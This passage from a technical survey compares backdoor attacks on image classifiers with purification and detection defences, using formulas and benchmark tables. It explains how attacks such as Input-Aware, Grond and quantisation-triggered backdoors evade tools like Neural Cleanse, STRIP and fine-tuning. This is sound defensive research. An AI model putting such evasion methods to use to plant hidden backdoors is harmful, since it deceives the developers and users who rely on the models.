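Here T\* is the trigger function that best sends images to the target class t for a given f. Solving this exactly is impractical, so the attacker alternates between training the classifier and training the trigger generator. For 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, the attacker trains the classifier on clean images and on images triggered by the current generator. The attacker also trains a copy of the generator to send images to class t more reliably, and this copy replaces the original after each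 epoch. The attacker then freezes the generator and trains only the classifier. Without this last stage, the classifier did not reach normal accuracy on clean images for datasets harder than MNIST.

Doan and colleagues describe LIRA as the first attack to learn both the trigger function and the classifier, although Input-Aware had already trained its pattern generator and classifier jointly. LIRA perhaps contributes more by showing how faint the noise can be. With ε at 0.005, the residual is at most about 1/200 of the size of the input, and the ASR was 100% on all four datasets. In the same kind of human test as WaNet's, people answered wrongly 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. In *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) report a nearly optimal attack even with ε at 0.002.

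LIRA's noise depends on the image, but LIRA uses neither a diversity loss nor cross-trigger training, and Doan and colleagues do not report testing one image's noise on another. Its triggers could therefore be as specific to their images as Input-Aware's, or as transferable as ISSBA's are on faces.

| Attack | Same for every image | Varies with the image | Does one image's residual or pattern work on another? | What the attacker controls |
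|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-Aware | The generator | Mask and pattern | Rarely; training penalises it | The training run |
| WaNet | The warping field | Only the resulting pixel changes | No test reported, but the warp itself works on any image | The training run |
| ISSBA | The encoder and the string | The residual | 23.3% of the time on ImageNet, 98.1% on faces | Some of the training data |
| LIRA | The generator | Faint noise | No test reported | The training run |

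### No small pattern that works on every image

To decide whether the mask it finds for a class is unusually small, Neural Cleanse gives each class the score

|mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The defence flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

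As an invented example, suppose that a classifier with ten classes has a BadNets backdoor, and that the search finds masks of 20, 60, 75, 85, 90, 98, 102, 110, 118 and 130 pixels. The median is 94 and the MAD is 17.5. The 20-pixel mask is 74 pixels below the median, so its score is 74/(1.4826 × 17.5), or 2.85. Neural Cleanse flags that mask's class, and the defender can use the reconstructed patch to repair the classifier.

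Suppose the attacker used Input-Aware instead. Neural Cleanse still searches for one mask and one pattern that work on all images, but the classifier has been trained to ignore a pattern on any image other than the one it was made for. The search can succeed only by overwriting enough of the image to make it look like the target class, as it does for every other class. The target's mask might grow from 20 pixels to 88. The median stays at 94, the MAD falls to 12.5, and the target class scores only 6/(1.4826 × 12.5), or 0.32. The highest score is now 1.94, for the class with the largest mask, so Neural Cleanse flags nothing and makes no repair.

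The ablation in the Input-Aware paper supports this explanation. Without cross-trigger training, the attack's patterns worked on any image, and it scored 9.43 on Neural Cleanse. Nguyen and Tran report that the full version stays below the detection threshold on all three datasets they tested. Varying the trigger from image to image is therefore not enough to evade Neural Cleanse if the same small change can still activate the backdoor on every image.

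WaNet evades Neural Cleanse's search for a different reason. A single warp, M, triggers the backdoor on every image, but Neural Cleanse can only overwrite pixels with fixed values, and the values a warp produces depend on the image. A defender who searched over smooth warps could in principle recover M. For Input-Aware, ISSBA and LIRA, the part shared across images is a neural network, which would be much harder to reconstruct.

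Neural Cleanse can also give a backdoored model a high score without reconstructing its trigger. When Li and colleagues repeated their experiments with VGG-16, another convolutional network, ISSBA had a higher Neural Cleanse score on the face dataset than BadNets or Blended did. This fits the finding that ISSBA's residuals transfer between faces. However, the reconstructed patterns did not resemble the trigger. A defender may therefore have reason to suspect the model but lack a good pattern for repairing it.

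I-BAU and SAU are purification methods that search for perturbations. I-BAU assumes, like Neural Cleanse, that one change works for all images. SAU doesn't assume this, but it may miss triggers larger than its perturbation size limit. LIRA's noise should fit easily within most limits, while ISSBA's largest pixel changes may not.

### Triggers that do not survive mixing

STRIP, from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, checks inputs while the model is in use. It does not repair the model, but its assumption about triggers is useful for understanding these attacks. STRIP works as follows:

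1. Blend the incoming image with each of N clean images, such as 100.
2. Run the model on all the blends and record the probability it gives to each class.
3. Calculate how uncertain these predictions are, and flag the image if the uncertainty is unusually low.

The measure of uncertainty is the average entropy,

H = −(1/N) × sum over blends n and classes i of y(n, i) log₂ y(n, i)

where y(n, i) is the probability of class i for blend n. If the model is certain about every blend, H is zero. If it is always split evenly between two classes, H is 1.

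When an ordinary 8 is blended with other handwritten digits, the model's predictions are uncertain and vary between blends. If the 8 carries a BadNets patch, the patch remains recognisable in the blends, and the model keeps confidently predicting the target class. The defender measures H, the entropy of these predictions, on clean images and sets the threshold so that STRIP wrongly flags, for example, 1% of them. At that setting, STRIP caught all the triggered images in three tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. It also caught an overlay that covered the whole image at 70% transparency, so the trigger can be large as long as it still works when another picture is mixed in.

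Input-Aware breaks that assumption almost by design. Once STRIP mixes in another picture, the pattern no longer matches the image, and cross-trigger training has taught the classifier to ignore mismatched patterns. Its predictions on the blends are therefore about as uncertain as its predictions on blends of a clean image. The trigger can survive other changes to the image. When Nguyen and Tran smoothed the triggered CIFAR-10 images with a small filter, the ASR stayed at 99.61%, while accuracy on clean images fell to 69.30%.

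When STRIP blends a WaNet image with a second picture, the second picture has not been warped, so the blend is no longer a properly warped image. Doan and colleagues give a similar explanation for LIRA: the noise generated for one picture may not match the noise the generator would make for the blend. ISSBA is also harder for STRIP to detect than BadNets or Blended, but a mismatch between trigger and image can't fully explain this, at least on faces, where residuals transfer well from one image to another. Blending also weakens the residual, which may be part of the reason.

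Gao and colleagues limited STRIP to triggers that work on any input, partly because they saw little reason for an attacker to use anything else. An attacker who has to compute a separate change for each image could instead use an adversarial example, a change that fools an ordinary classifier without any tampering with its training. The later attacks weaken this argument. Once trained, the Input-Aware generator produces a mask and pattern for a CIFAR-10 image in about 3 milliseconds, with no new search against the classifier. The ISSBA attacker does not need to know anything about the classifier.

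Even a fixed patch can violate STRIP's assumption if it works only on some classes. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to classify images from seven classes, from aeroplanes to frogs, as "horse" when they carried a patch, with an average ASR of 98.20%. On ships and trucks, the same patch succeeded less than 20% of the time. Triggered and clean images still had different distributions of H, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to use the difference. Gao and colleagues accept that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers under its normal assumptions.

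Some detectors do not depend on a trigger that survives mixing. Beatrix, introduced in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), looks for deviations from the Gram matrices that clean images produce. These matrices record how strongly different features in the network activate together. According to the paper, Beatrix significantly outperforms earlier defences against both Input-Aware and ISSBA. An attack that gives every image its own trigger can therefore still produce recognisably abnormal activations inside the network.

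### No visible local patch

Some defences look for the part of an image that determined the classifier's decision. SentiNet, for example, uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a prediction. If the same small region dominates in many different images, it probably contains a trigger. As Li and colleagues point out, this approach works only if the trigger is compact, large enough to show up on the map, and similar across images.

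WaNet, ISSBA and LIRA spread their changes over the whole picture, so there is no such region to find. Blended's original overlay also covered the whole image, although it did not depend on the input. Nguyen and Tran describe Input-Aware's visible patterns as unnatural, yet its heat maps are also spread out, which they attribute to the classifier having to compare the pattern with the rest of the image. A person might therefore notice an Input-Aware trigger that Grad-CAM misses, but both are likely to miss a LIRA trigger.

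### Methods that do not search for the trigger

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many tools for reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but work poorly against triggers made for each input. This is a problem for Neural Cleanse, but it does not show that fine-tuning or pruning will also fail, because neither searches for the trigger. Nguyen and Tran's Input-Aware paper lists Fine-Pruning as one of two existing model defences that do not assume an image-independent trigger.

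Li and colleagues argue that pruning still depends indirectly on the trigger. A network may need only a few separate neurons to recognise a simple, fixed pattern, and these stay inactive on clean images. A trigger that varies is more complicated, so recognising it may involve neurons that are also needed for clean images. This is a plausible hypothesis about how the network stores the backdoor, but it applies most directly to Fine-Pruning, which removes inactive neurons. CLP instead looks for channels that are unusually sensitive to small changes. LIRA requires a very small change to have a very large effect, so CLP could find its backdoor more easily than one triggered by a visible patch, unless the network spreads that sensitivity over many channels.

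The effect of fine-tuning is just as hard to predict. An Input-Aware model has to detect whether a pattern matches an image, and a WaNet model has to distinguish one warp from slightly altered copies. Fine-tuning might easily disrupt such precise responses. But if these responses rely on the same features as the ordinary task, fine-tuning on clean images could help preserve them.

The papers that introduced the four attacks all report that Fine-Pruning did not remove the backdoor. However, they show how accuracy changes as more neurons are pruned and don't describe the fine-tuning that completes the method, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would have removed these backdoors.

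## Do input-dependent triggers defeat purification in practice?

Input-dependent triggers usually do not defeat purification on small image classifiers. After fine-tuning, ANP or SAU, the published ASR of Input-Aware and WaNet is mostly a few per cent, about the same as for BadNets. Static overlays such as Blended are often harder to remove. There are fewer figures for ISSBA, but they also suggest that purification usually works.

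### Attack success after purification

BackdoorBench covers all three attacks. Its paper shows the results for each attack as heat maps of the defence effectiveness rate, which combines the changes in ASR and clean accuracy. The individual figures are in a supplement and an online leaderboard. Two later papers report ASR and clean accuracy separately for some of the same combinations of attack and defence.

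*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) ran BackdoorBench's versions of ANP and SAU on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, to compare them with its own method of picking clean examples out of a poisoned training set. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used SAU as a baseline for its own adversarial unlearning method, BI-BAU. Because both papers propose competing methods, their results are unlikely to be biased in favour of the older defences, which makes the low ASRs more convincing. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by the ASR, in per cent.

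| Method | Reported in | BadNets | Input-Aware | WaNet | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* | 90.00 / 99.70 | 91.96 / 99.90 | 89.54 / 99.90 | 88.18 / 99.10 |
| SAU | Same | 85.21 / 3.00 | 85.75 / 6.80 | 83.71 / 1.80 | 80.81 / 2.70 |
| BI-BAU (targeted version) | Same | 83.81 / 2.40 | 86.70 / 5.10 | 85.48 / 2.20 | 84.61 / 1.60 |
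| SAU | *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* | 92.97 / 2.72 | 94.91 / 0.45 | 93.11 / 1.81 | – |
| ANP | Same | 92.08 / 1.27 | 93.08 / 2.08 | 92.48 / 0.60 | – |

No input-dependent trigger in this table keeps an ASR above 7%, and these triggers don't consistently keep a higher ASR than fixed ones. After SAU, Input-Aware has a higher ASR than BadNets in one paper and a lower one in the other. WaNet has a lower ASR than BadNets in all four comparisons.

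Removing input-dependent triggers may reduce clean accuracy more, however. In the first set of results, SAU lowers it by 4.8 points on BadNets, 5.8 on WaNet, 6.2 on Input-Aware and 7.4 on ISSBA. But the difference between the two papers is larger than the differences between these attacks. After SAU, the WaNet model has a clean accuracy of 83.71% in one paper and 93.11% in the other, so the set-up seems to matter more than the attack.

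SAU's worst result in the unlearning paper is against SIG, an attack that adds the same faint wave pattern to every image and leaves the labels of the poisoned examples correct. SIG still succeeded on 35.22% of triggered images after SAU repaired the model.

The available figures for plain fine-tuning are second-hand. They come from *Backdoor Defense on CIFAR-10 IAD attack* ("IAD" is Input-Aware) and *Backdoor Defense on CIFAR-10 WaNet attack*, two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. The entries date from May 2024 and use ResNet18. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 0.46% for Input-Aware and 1.10% for WaNet, and clean accuracy stayed above 93%. The pages don't describe the set-up in detail, and the set-up can determine the result, as it did in Xu and colleagues' BadNets runs.

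With ANP, WaNet's ASR is 0.60% in the table above but 13.84% on Wizwand. The difference may come from the choice of pruning threshold, to which ANP is very sensitive.

I-BAU is harder to judge because evaluations of it disagree. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* describes it as performing poorly against most attacks. Wu and colleagues found that it did relatively well against all but a few attacks at all five poisoning rates. I-BAU looks for one perturbation that works on every image, so the Input-Aware attack should be among its harder cases, but neither of these overall findings establishes that.

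Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse all include some training on clean images, and Wu and colleagues found that the results of all three vary with the poisoning rate much as those of fine-tuning do. A good result against Input-Aware or WaNet at 10% poisoning may therefore not hold at 1% or 5%.

Neural Cleanse might remove an input-dependent backdoor by accident. It flagged neither attack in Nguyen and Tran's tests, but it sometimes raises false alarms. If it flagged an Input-Aware model for an irrelevant reason, the fine-tuning that follows might remove the backdoor even though the reconstructed trigger was wrong. A low attack success rate after Neural Cleanse therefore doesn't show that it found the trigger.

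Of the methods with separate figures here, SAU works well against all three attacks, fine-tuning works well against the two for which it has results, and ANP works well against Input-Aware but not reliably against WaNet. The evidence is not enough to rank FT-SAM, Fine-Pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU in the same way.

BackdoorBench trains its WaNet and Input-Aware models at a constant learning rate, which lowers their starting clean accuracy and can make fine-tuning look like an improvement. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) avoids this problem for WaNet by gradually lowering the learning rate for its CIFAR models, as it does for BadNets.

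### Searching a wider space than pixel patches

Neural Cleanse fails to reconstruct these triggers because it can only overwrite pixels with fixed values. Three later methods also use trigger inversion but search for a broader range of image changes. All three need access to the model's weights and some clean images.

FeatureRE, from 2022, assumes that a trigger may look different in every image but still cause much the same change inside the network. It splits the classifier into a first part A, which turns an image into internal activations, and a second part B, which turns the activations into a class. It then trains an image-to-image network F to produce triggered images, and learns a mask m over the activations. In simplified form, for a candidate class t, the search solves

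min over F, m of [ average over x of ℓ(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x) + m ⊙ c), t) ]

where c is the average of A(F(x)) over the clean images. Replacing a few of an image's activations with this shared value should be enough to send it to class t. Three limits keep the search from finding a trivial answer: F(x) has to stay close to x, the mask has to be small, and the masked activations of F(x) have to be nearly the same for every image.

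FeatureRE allows for Input-Aware's changing patterns as long as the classifier recognises them all in a similar way. The repair then alters the activations that the mask selects. FeatureRE needs much more computation than Neural Cleanse, because the defender must train an image generator for each candidate class instead of fitting one mask and one pattern.

UNICORN, from 2023, keeps the Neural Cleanse formula but also learns where to apply it:

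x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ p)

Here φ transforms the image and φ⁻¹ transforms it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary Neural Cleanse search. If φ converts the image to frequencies, overwriting some of them with a fixed p changes the pixels differently in each image. UNICORN searches for φ, φ⁻¹, m and p together. It must also ensure that φ⁻¹ undoes φ and that x′ still resembles x, and learning the two transformations makes each search take more computation.

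Widening the search for triggers does not always improve it, because a sufficiently flexible generator can turn almost any picture into almost any class, even if the classifier has no backdoor. The defence therefore relies on limits on image change and mask size to distinguish a trigger from an ordinary adversarial change, but a limit that suits LIRA's faint noise may exclude Input-Aware's visible patterns.

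BTI-DBF, from 2024, approaches the problem from the other side. It first looks for the activations that the classifier uses on clean images, by solving

min over m of [ average over (x, y) of ℓ(B(m ⊙ A(x)), y) − ℓ(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x)), y) ]

BTI-DBF first selects activations so that they are enough for a correct prediction and the remaining ones are not. It then trains a generator to alter an image slightly, in a way that changes the remaining activations a lot and the selected ones very little. Neither step uses a target class, so the defender doesn't have to search the classes one by one. In the BTI-DBF(U) version, the defender fine-tunes the classifier on the generated images with their correct labels. The method depends on separating the two sets of activations, which becomes difficult if the backdoor uses many of the same activations as the ordinary task.

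Wizwand lists results for FeatureRE and BTI-DBF(U) but not UNICORN. It also lists BAN, a 2024 method that disturbs the network's neurons, as ANP does, but uses the disturbance for fine-tuning instead of pruning. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR. Where the pages list two values for a method, the cell gives the range.

| Method | Input-Aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.83–93.17 / 97.10–97.88 | 93.57 / 99.37 |
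| Fine-tuning | 94.11 / 0.46 | 93.05 / 1.10 |
| ANP | 92.50 / 0.44 | 93.06 / 13.84 |
| BAN | 92.36–92.78 / 1.47–1.48 | 92.05–92.18 / 0.87–0.91 |
| FeatureRE | 92.73 / 0.00 | 93.67 / 0.03 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 89.54 / 1.59 | 90.30 / 4.89 |

FeatureRE almost eliminates both attacks with hardly any loss of accuracy. This suggests that whatever it found has much the same effect inside the network as the real trigger, though it doesn't show that FeatureRE recovered the original pattern or warp. BTI-DBF(U) also works, but it lowers clean accuracy by more than three points on each attack.

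However, plain fine-tuning does better than BTI-DBF(U) on both measures and comes close to FeatureRE, without reconstructing a trigger. A defender who only wants to remove Input-Aware or WaNet may not need a more elaborate trigger search. The search is more useful for finding out whether a model has a backdoor and which class it targets. It could also help against backdoors that fine-tuning doesn't remove, but these results don't cover that case.

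*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) tries to reconstruct the change that a trigger causes in the network's internal representation, and tests this approach on both WaNet and an input-dependent attack. The approach is most useful when the change inside the network is simpler than the change in the pixels, which FeatureRE also assumes. FeatureRE's results suggest that this can be true even for Input-Aware, which trains the classifier not to respond to reused patterns.

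### Cleaning the image instead of the model

Input purification gives a less favourable picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, introduce TRIM, which needs only the classifier's predictions and no clean data. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions with a segmentation model, and set aside any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, since it probably shows the main object or the background.
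2. Fill in each remaining region using its surroundings, and run the classifier again. If the predicted class changes, treat the region as suspicious.
3. Fill in all the suspicious regions of the original image at once, and use the classifier's prediction for the result.

TRIM also stores a numerical summary of each region it checks, so it can reuse the earlier decision when a very similar region appears in a later image.

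The main tests on CIFAR-10 use ResNet-50, usually with 10% poisoning. TRIM lowers the attack success rate (ASR) of a 3 by 3 pixel BadNets patch from 97.17% to 3.30%. For the Input-Aware attack, TRIM lowers the ASR only from 98.12% to 16.34%, and clean accuracy falls from 90.56% to 86.03%.

The three defences the paper compares with TRIM also do worse on Input-Aware. ZIP and ShrinkPad alter the image, while the paper classes FLARE as a method for detecting suspicious inputs or backdoor behaviour. The table shows the percentage ASR after each defence.

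| Method | BadNets patch | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 3.30 | 16.34 |
| FLARE | 12.09 | 21.60 |
| ZIP | 5.56 | 31.40 |
| ShrinkPad | 7.42 | 47.30 |

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give two reasons for TRIM's result. Highly sample-specific patterns are less likely to match the stored regions, and they can be harder to isolate by testing one region at a time. The first reason is hard to reconcile with TRIM's design, because TRIM runs the full test on any region that has no match. A missing match should therefore slow TRIM down but should not by itself let a trigger through.

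The second reason is more plausible, though the paper's other results narrow it down. TRIM reduces the ASR to 3.56% for the Dynamic attack, whose triggers also vary in appearance or location. It reduces the ASR to 3.45% for images with two separate triggers and 2.03% for a trigger with several scattered parts, so neither variation nor multiple parts can be the whole explanation. Input-Aware's pattern may instead overlap with the main object or fall inside a region that TRIM set aside as too large. Nguyen and Tran's heat maps for Input-Aware were spread out, which fits this account, but these experiments did not measure how often TRIM's regions contained the pattern.

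TRIM's tests do not include WaNet, ISSBA or LIRA, which alter the whole image, so there is no small region to fill in. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report an ASR of 6.13% for Blended, which normally also covers the whole image. But the table with that result describes the triggers as 3 by 3 pixels, so the test may have used a small blended patch.

*SemPurify* argues that masking methods struggle with distributed triggers, so it transforms the whole image, for example by blurring it, and then restores the content. Its tests on classifiers include WaNet but not Input-Aware. Blurring alone may not be enough against Input-Aware, which survived Nguyen and Tran's smoothing filter. The restoration step could still disrupt the trigger pattern, so blurring and restoration need to be tested together against Input-Aware.

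TRIM's running time also depends on image size. It fills regions in low-resolution images with a simple algorithm that takes about 0.02 seconds, but for larger images it uses an image generator that takes about 5.87 seconds per region on the test machine. TRIM avoids this delay mainly by keeping a store of earlier regions, which works poorly for Input-Aware patterns.

### Is it the variation that makes a backdoor hard to remove?

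The evidence suggests that the answer depends on whether the defence purifies the input or changes the model. Input purification is less effective against Input-Aware than against a patch. For defences that change the model, the backdoors that are hardest to remove in this evidence often have static triggers. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023), which introduced FT-SAM, gives Blended and LF as examples of attacks that fine-tuning cannot resist. Both use the same trigger for every image, and LF limits its trigger to smooth, low-frequency changes.

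WaNet is not a very clean test of input dependence. BackdoorBench's table of attacks lists it as both static and sample-specific, the latter because its pixel changes vary, while the paper's text groups it with dynamic attacks. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* calls WaNet's changes input-agnostic. Input-Aware is a better test because its training penalises patterns that work on more than one image. In Wizwand's figures, fine-tuning and ANP each brought its ASR below 0.5%.

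Invisibility doesn't explain the differences either. WaNet, Blended and LF all use triggers that are hard to see, but WaNet's backdoor is often easy to remove, while the other two resist fine-tuning. Input-Aware's backdoor is also easy to remove, although Wu and colleagues found that its triggers are often highly visible, because nothing in its training limits how they look. Covering the whole image is not enough to protect a backdoor, since WaNet's trigger does this too.

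In both Input-Aware and WaNet, the attacker controls the training run. The attacks use this control mainly to make the classifier reject mismatched patterns and altered warps, in order to evade detectors and trigger inversion. They do not train the backdoor to survive further changes to the weights, so it can be fragile even though the attacker controls training. ISSBA uses input-dependent triggers without requiring such control, but SAU removed that attack as well.

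Li and colleagues suggested that a varying trigger might involve many neurons that clean images also need, which would make pruning difficult. ANP's results for Input-Aware on ResNet18 count against this. ANP reduced the ASR to 0.44% in one experiment and 2.08% in another, with clean accuracy of at least 92.5%. If the backdoor and the ordinary task had shared most of their neurons, removing the backdoor by pruning should also have lowered clean accuracy. WaNet's backdoor may be harder to separate from the ordinary task, since its ASR was still 13.84% after ANP in one of two tests.

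Measurements by Wu and colleagues may point to a different explanation. They measured how quickly the loss on triggered images changes as the weights of a backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 move, using CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. They used 1,024 randomly chosen images to estimate the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. A large eigenvalue means that the loss surface is sharp in at least one direction.

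For LF, SIG and another static attack, the surface was flatter for triggered images than for clean ones. For Input-Aware, ISSBA and WaNet, the surface for triggered images could be very sharp. Among the static triggers, only BadNets had a very sharp surface.

A backdoor in a sharp region might be easier to disrupt, because a small change in the weights can greatly raise the loss on triggered images. This would fit the findings that fine-tuning can remove BadNets, Input-Aware and WaNet but struggles with LF, and that SAU did worst against SIG. It would also help explain why backdoors with precise triggers can evade a trigger search yet disappear when the weights change. Having to reject near misses protects Input-Aware from Neural Cleanse but may make its backdoor more dependent on exact weights.

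This remains an inference from separate experiments. Wu and colleagues did not test whether sharpness predicts removal, and they say that more study is needed on how to measure sharpness accurately and how it relates to performance. Nguyen and Tran's ablations examined mismatched patterns and detection, not removal. A direct test would be to train one Input-Aware model with cross-trigger training and one without, match their starting accuracy and attack success rate, and fine-tune both in the same way.

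The choice of network could also affect such a test. Wu and colleagues found that WaNet, ISSBA and a third attack generally reached lower ASRs on VGG19-BN than on the two networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry activations past some layers), which VGG19-BN lacks. A low ASR after purification on VGG19-BN might therefore partly reflect a weaker attack. This is less of a concern for the ResNet18 results above, where the attacks succeeded on at least 97% of triggered images in every experiment with a reported pre-defence figure.

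## Can any purification method withstand an attacker who plans for it?

Input-Aware and WaNet were designed to evade trigger searches and human inspection, and ordinary purification mostly removes their backdoors. Attacks designed to survive purification do much better. In the main test of Grond, an attack published in 2025, none of nine purification methods brought the attack success rate below 80%. Some newer defences have held up against attacks aimed at them, but the defences' own designers built those attacks. Theoretical results rule out a defence that works for every possible network, but they don't rule out defences that rely on some structure in the task.

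### Hiding the backdoor in the features

Some defences filter the training data. The defender trains a model on the suspect dataset and examines its internal representations, where triggered images usually form a cluster apart from the genuine images of the target class. The defender then deletes that cluster and retrains. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks to prevent this separation. One of them, Adap-Blend, adapts the Blended overlay and requires no control over training.

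The attacker leaves the correct labels on some triggered images and uses weaker, more varied trigger overlays in training than at test time. The model then cannot rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the ordinary content of the picture, which makes its internal representations of triggered and clean images more similar.

With 150 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, SPECTRE, the strongest filter tested, found 96.4% of the mislabelled images from plain Blended but only 6.9% of those from Adap-Blend. After retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was 5.7% for Blended and 69.0% for Adap-Blend. The disguise weakens the attack, since Adap-Blend's ASR was only 76.5% before any defence, compared with 89.0% for Blended. It is also less effective when the attacker adds more poison, and the filters did noticeably better with 1,000 mislabelled images. Input-dependent triggers did not hide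 the mislabelled images from SPECTRE, which found at least 99.8% of those from Input-Aware and ISSBA.

### Spreading the backdoor through the weights

Adap-Blend targets data filters, so it may not withstand purification. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it along with 11 other existing attacks in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the trigger. In the backdoored networks, a few neurons changed far more than the rest. For the ten attacks they examined this way, pruning those neurons removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. A defender can't take this measurement without the trigger, but pruning and fine-tuning methods seem to work by affecting the same neurons indirectly.

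The Grond attack is designed to avoid creating neurons that a defender could single out. The attacker controls training and repeatedly measures the model's channel sensitivity, as the CLP defence does, to suppress any channel that stands out. This spreads the backdoor across the network. The trigger is a faint overlay, the same for every image, that resembles features of the target class.

The table shows ASR (%) on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and 5% poisoning. It includes two methods not described earlier, RNP and FST. RNP makes the network unlearn and then relearn clean images to identify which neurons to prune. FST fine-tunes the model while pushing its internal features away from their state after the attack.

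| Method | WaNet | Input-Aware | Adap-Blend | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.37 | 97.10 | 99.67 | 98.04 |
| Fine-Pruning | 4.60 | 1.22 | 95.50 | 99.73 |
| ANP | 0.49 | 0.71 | 67.73 | 94.01 |
| CLP | 2.12 | 0.74 | 99.62 | 87.89 |
| RNP | 3.17 | 0.42 | 1.56 | 85.22 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.99 | 2.16 | 98.73 | 94.28 |
| FT-SAM | 1.03 | 2.87 | 22.40 | 80.07 |
| I-BAU | 0.81 | 15.68 | 37.31 | 93.92 |
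| FST | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.19 | 99.92 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 4.89 | 1.59 | 7.09 | 99.00 |

Adap-Blend resists ANP, CLP, FT-SAM and I-BAU much better than plain Blended does, but RNP, FST and BTI-DBF(U) remove it more easily than they remove Blended. Hiding from a data filter therefore protects a backdoor against only some purification methods.

Grond resists removal mainly because the attacker spreads the backdoor through the network during training. On a second network design, FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.37% when the attacker used the same kind of trigger without spreading the backdoor, but only to 92.02% with spreading. Making the trigger vary with the image weakened the attack. A version with a separate perturbation for each image had an ASR of 69.33% before any defence and 24.56% after FT-SAM, compared with 98.04% and 80.07% for the fixed overlay. When Xu, Liu and colleagues added the spreading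 step to other attacks, BadNets and Blended became much harder to remove with ANP, but Input-Aware and WaNet became only slightly harder.

Even knowing the trigger did not help much. When Xu, Liu and colleagues pruned the neurons most sensitive to Grond's real trigger, clean accuracy fell too. Adding random noise to the weights cut clean accuracy from 94.16% to 84.30% but left the ASR above 96%. FeatureRE, which did well against Input-Aware and WaNet, flagged none of 20 Grond models.

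The nine methods did not include SAU or NAD, and most had only 1% of the training data and ran with default settings. A defender who retuned them for Grond might do better. Grond also requires the attacker to train the model and hand it over, so someone who can only add poisoned images to a dataset cannot use it as it stands.

### Backdoors that wait for compression

A model's developer usually trains it with 32-bit numbers. Before using it, an operator often compresses it by pruning weights or by quantisation, which rounds each weight w to a coarser grid. With a step size s, and leaving aside the limits at either end of the grid, the new weight is

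Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

If s is 0.01, a weight of 0.0149 becomes 0.01 and a weight of 0.0151 becomes 0.02. The two original weights are almost the same, but the rounded ones are a full step apart. An attacker who chooses the original weights with this in mind can make many small rounding errors add up to a backdoor. For the full model f, its quantised version f_Q, an input x with true label y, and target class t, the aim is

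f(x) = f(T(x)) = y, but f_Q(x) = y and f_Q(T(x)) = t

With a conditional backdoor, the trigger has almost no effect until the model is quantised. In CIFAR-10 experiments, *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 9–29% at full precision and 96–100% after 4-bit quantisation. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated the attack on Tiny ImageNet, with an ASR of 1.29% at full precision and above 90% at 8 bits. A defender who inspects the full-precision model therefore finds almost nothing wrong with it.

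Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR), a defence presented at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, is meant to remove both ordinary and conditional backdoors. It works on logits, the scores that a classifier gives to each class before choosing the highest. As Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, describe it, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a copy of the model to get clean images wrong until its accuracy is close to chance. The class that it now favours most on average is the suspected target class c.
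2. Fine-tune the original model on clean images from the other classes, so that c's logit stays well below the highest of the others.
3. Remove the inputs to the final layer whose connections to c changed most in step 2, and fine-tune briefly to recover accuracy on class c.

Writing z for the logits, the main penalty in step 2 is

max(0, z_c − max over j ≠ c of z_j + m)

with the margin m set to 3. A trigger, or the shift caused by rounding, must then raise c's score by much more than before to change the prediction. The penalty doesn't require the backdoor to be active yet, so the defender can apply it before compression.

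Yang and colleagues purified full-precision CIFAR-10 models with 1% clean data, then compressed them and measured the attack success rate (ASR). They tested two backdoors that activate only after quantisation and one that activates only after pruning. Their method cut the average ASR from 99.77% to 0.72% without lowering average clean accuracy. The average ASR was 2.14% with MNP, an older pruning method, 32.25% with I-BAU and 58.51% with Fine-Pruning. Two defences designed for quantisation worked against both quantisation backdoors but left the pruning backdoor's ASR above 99%.

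These are strong results, but all three conditional attacks are older than LMR, so none was designed to evade it. LMR also identifies only one target class, and an attacker could plan for that by using several. Yang and colleagues did not include Grond among their 12 attacks.

Their comparison also makes the earlier results on Input-Aware look less certain. In it, Fine-Pruning left the attack's ASR at 69.58% and I-BAU left it at 25.01%, whereas Xu, Liu and colleagues got 1.22% and 15.68%. They gave Fine-Pruning 5% of the training data, which may explain part of the difference.

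### Testing at one precision and deploying at another

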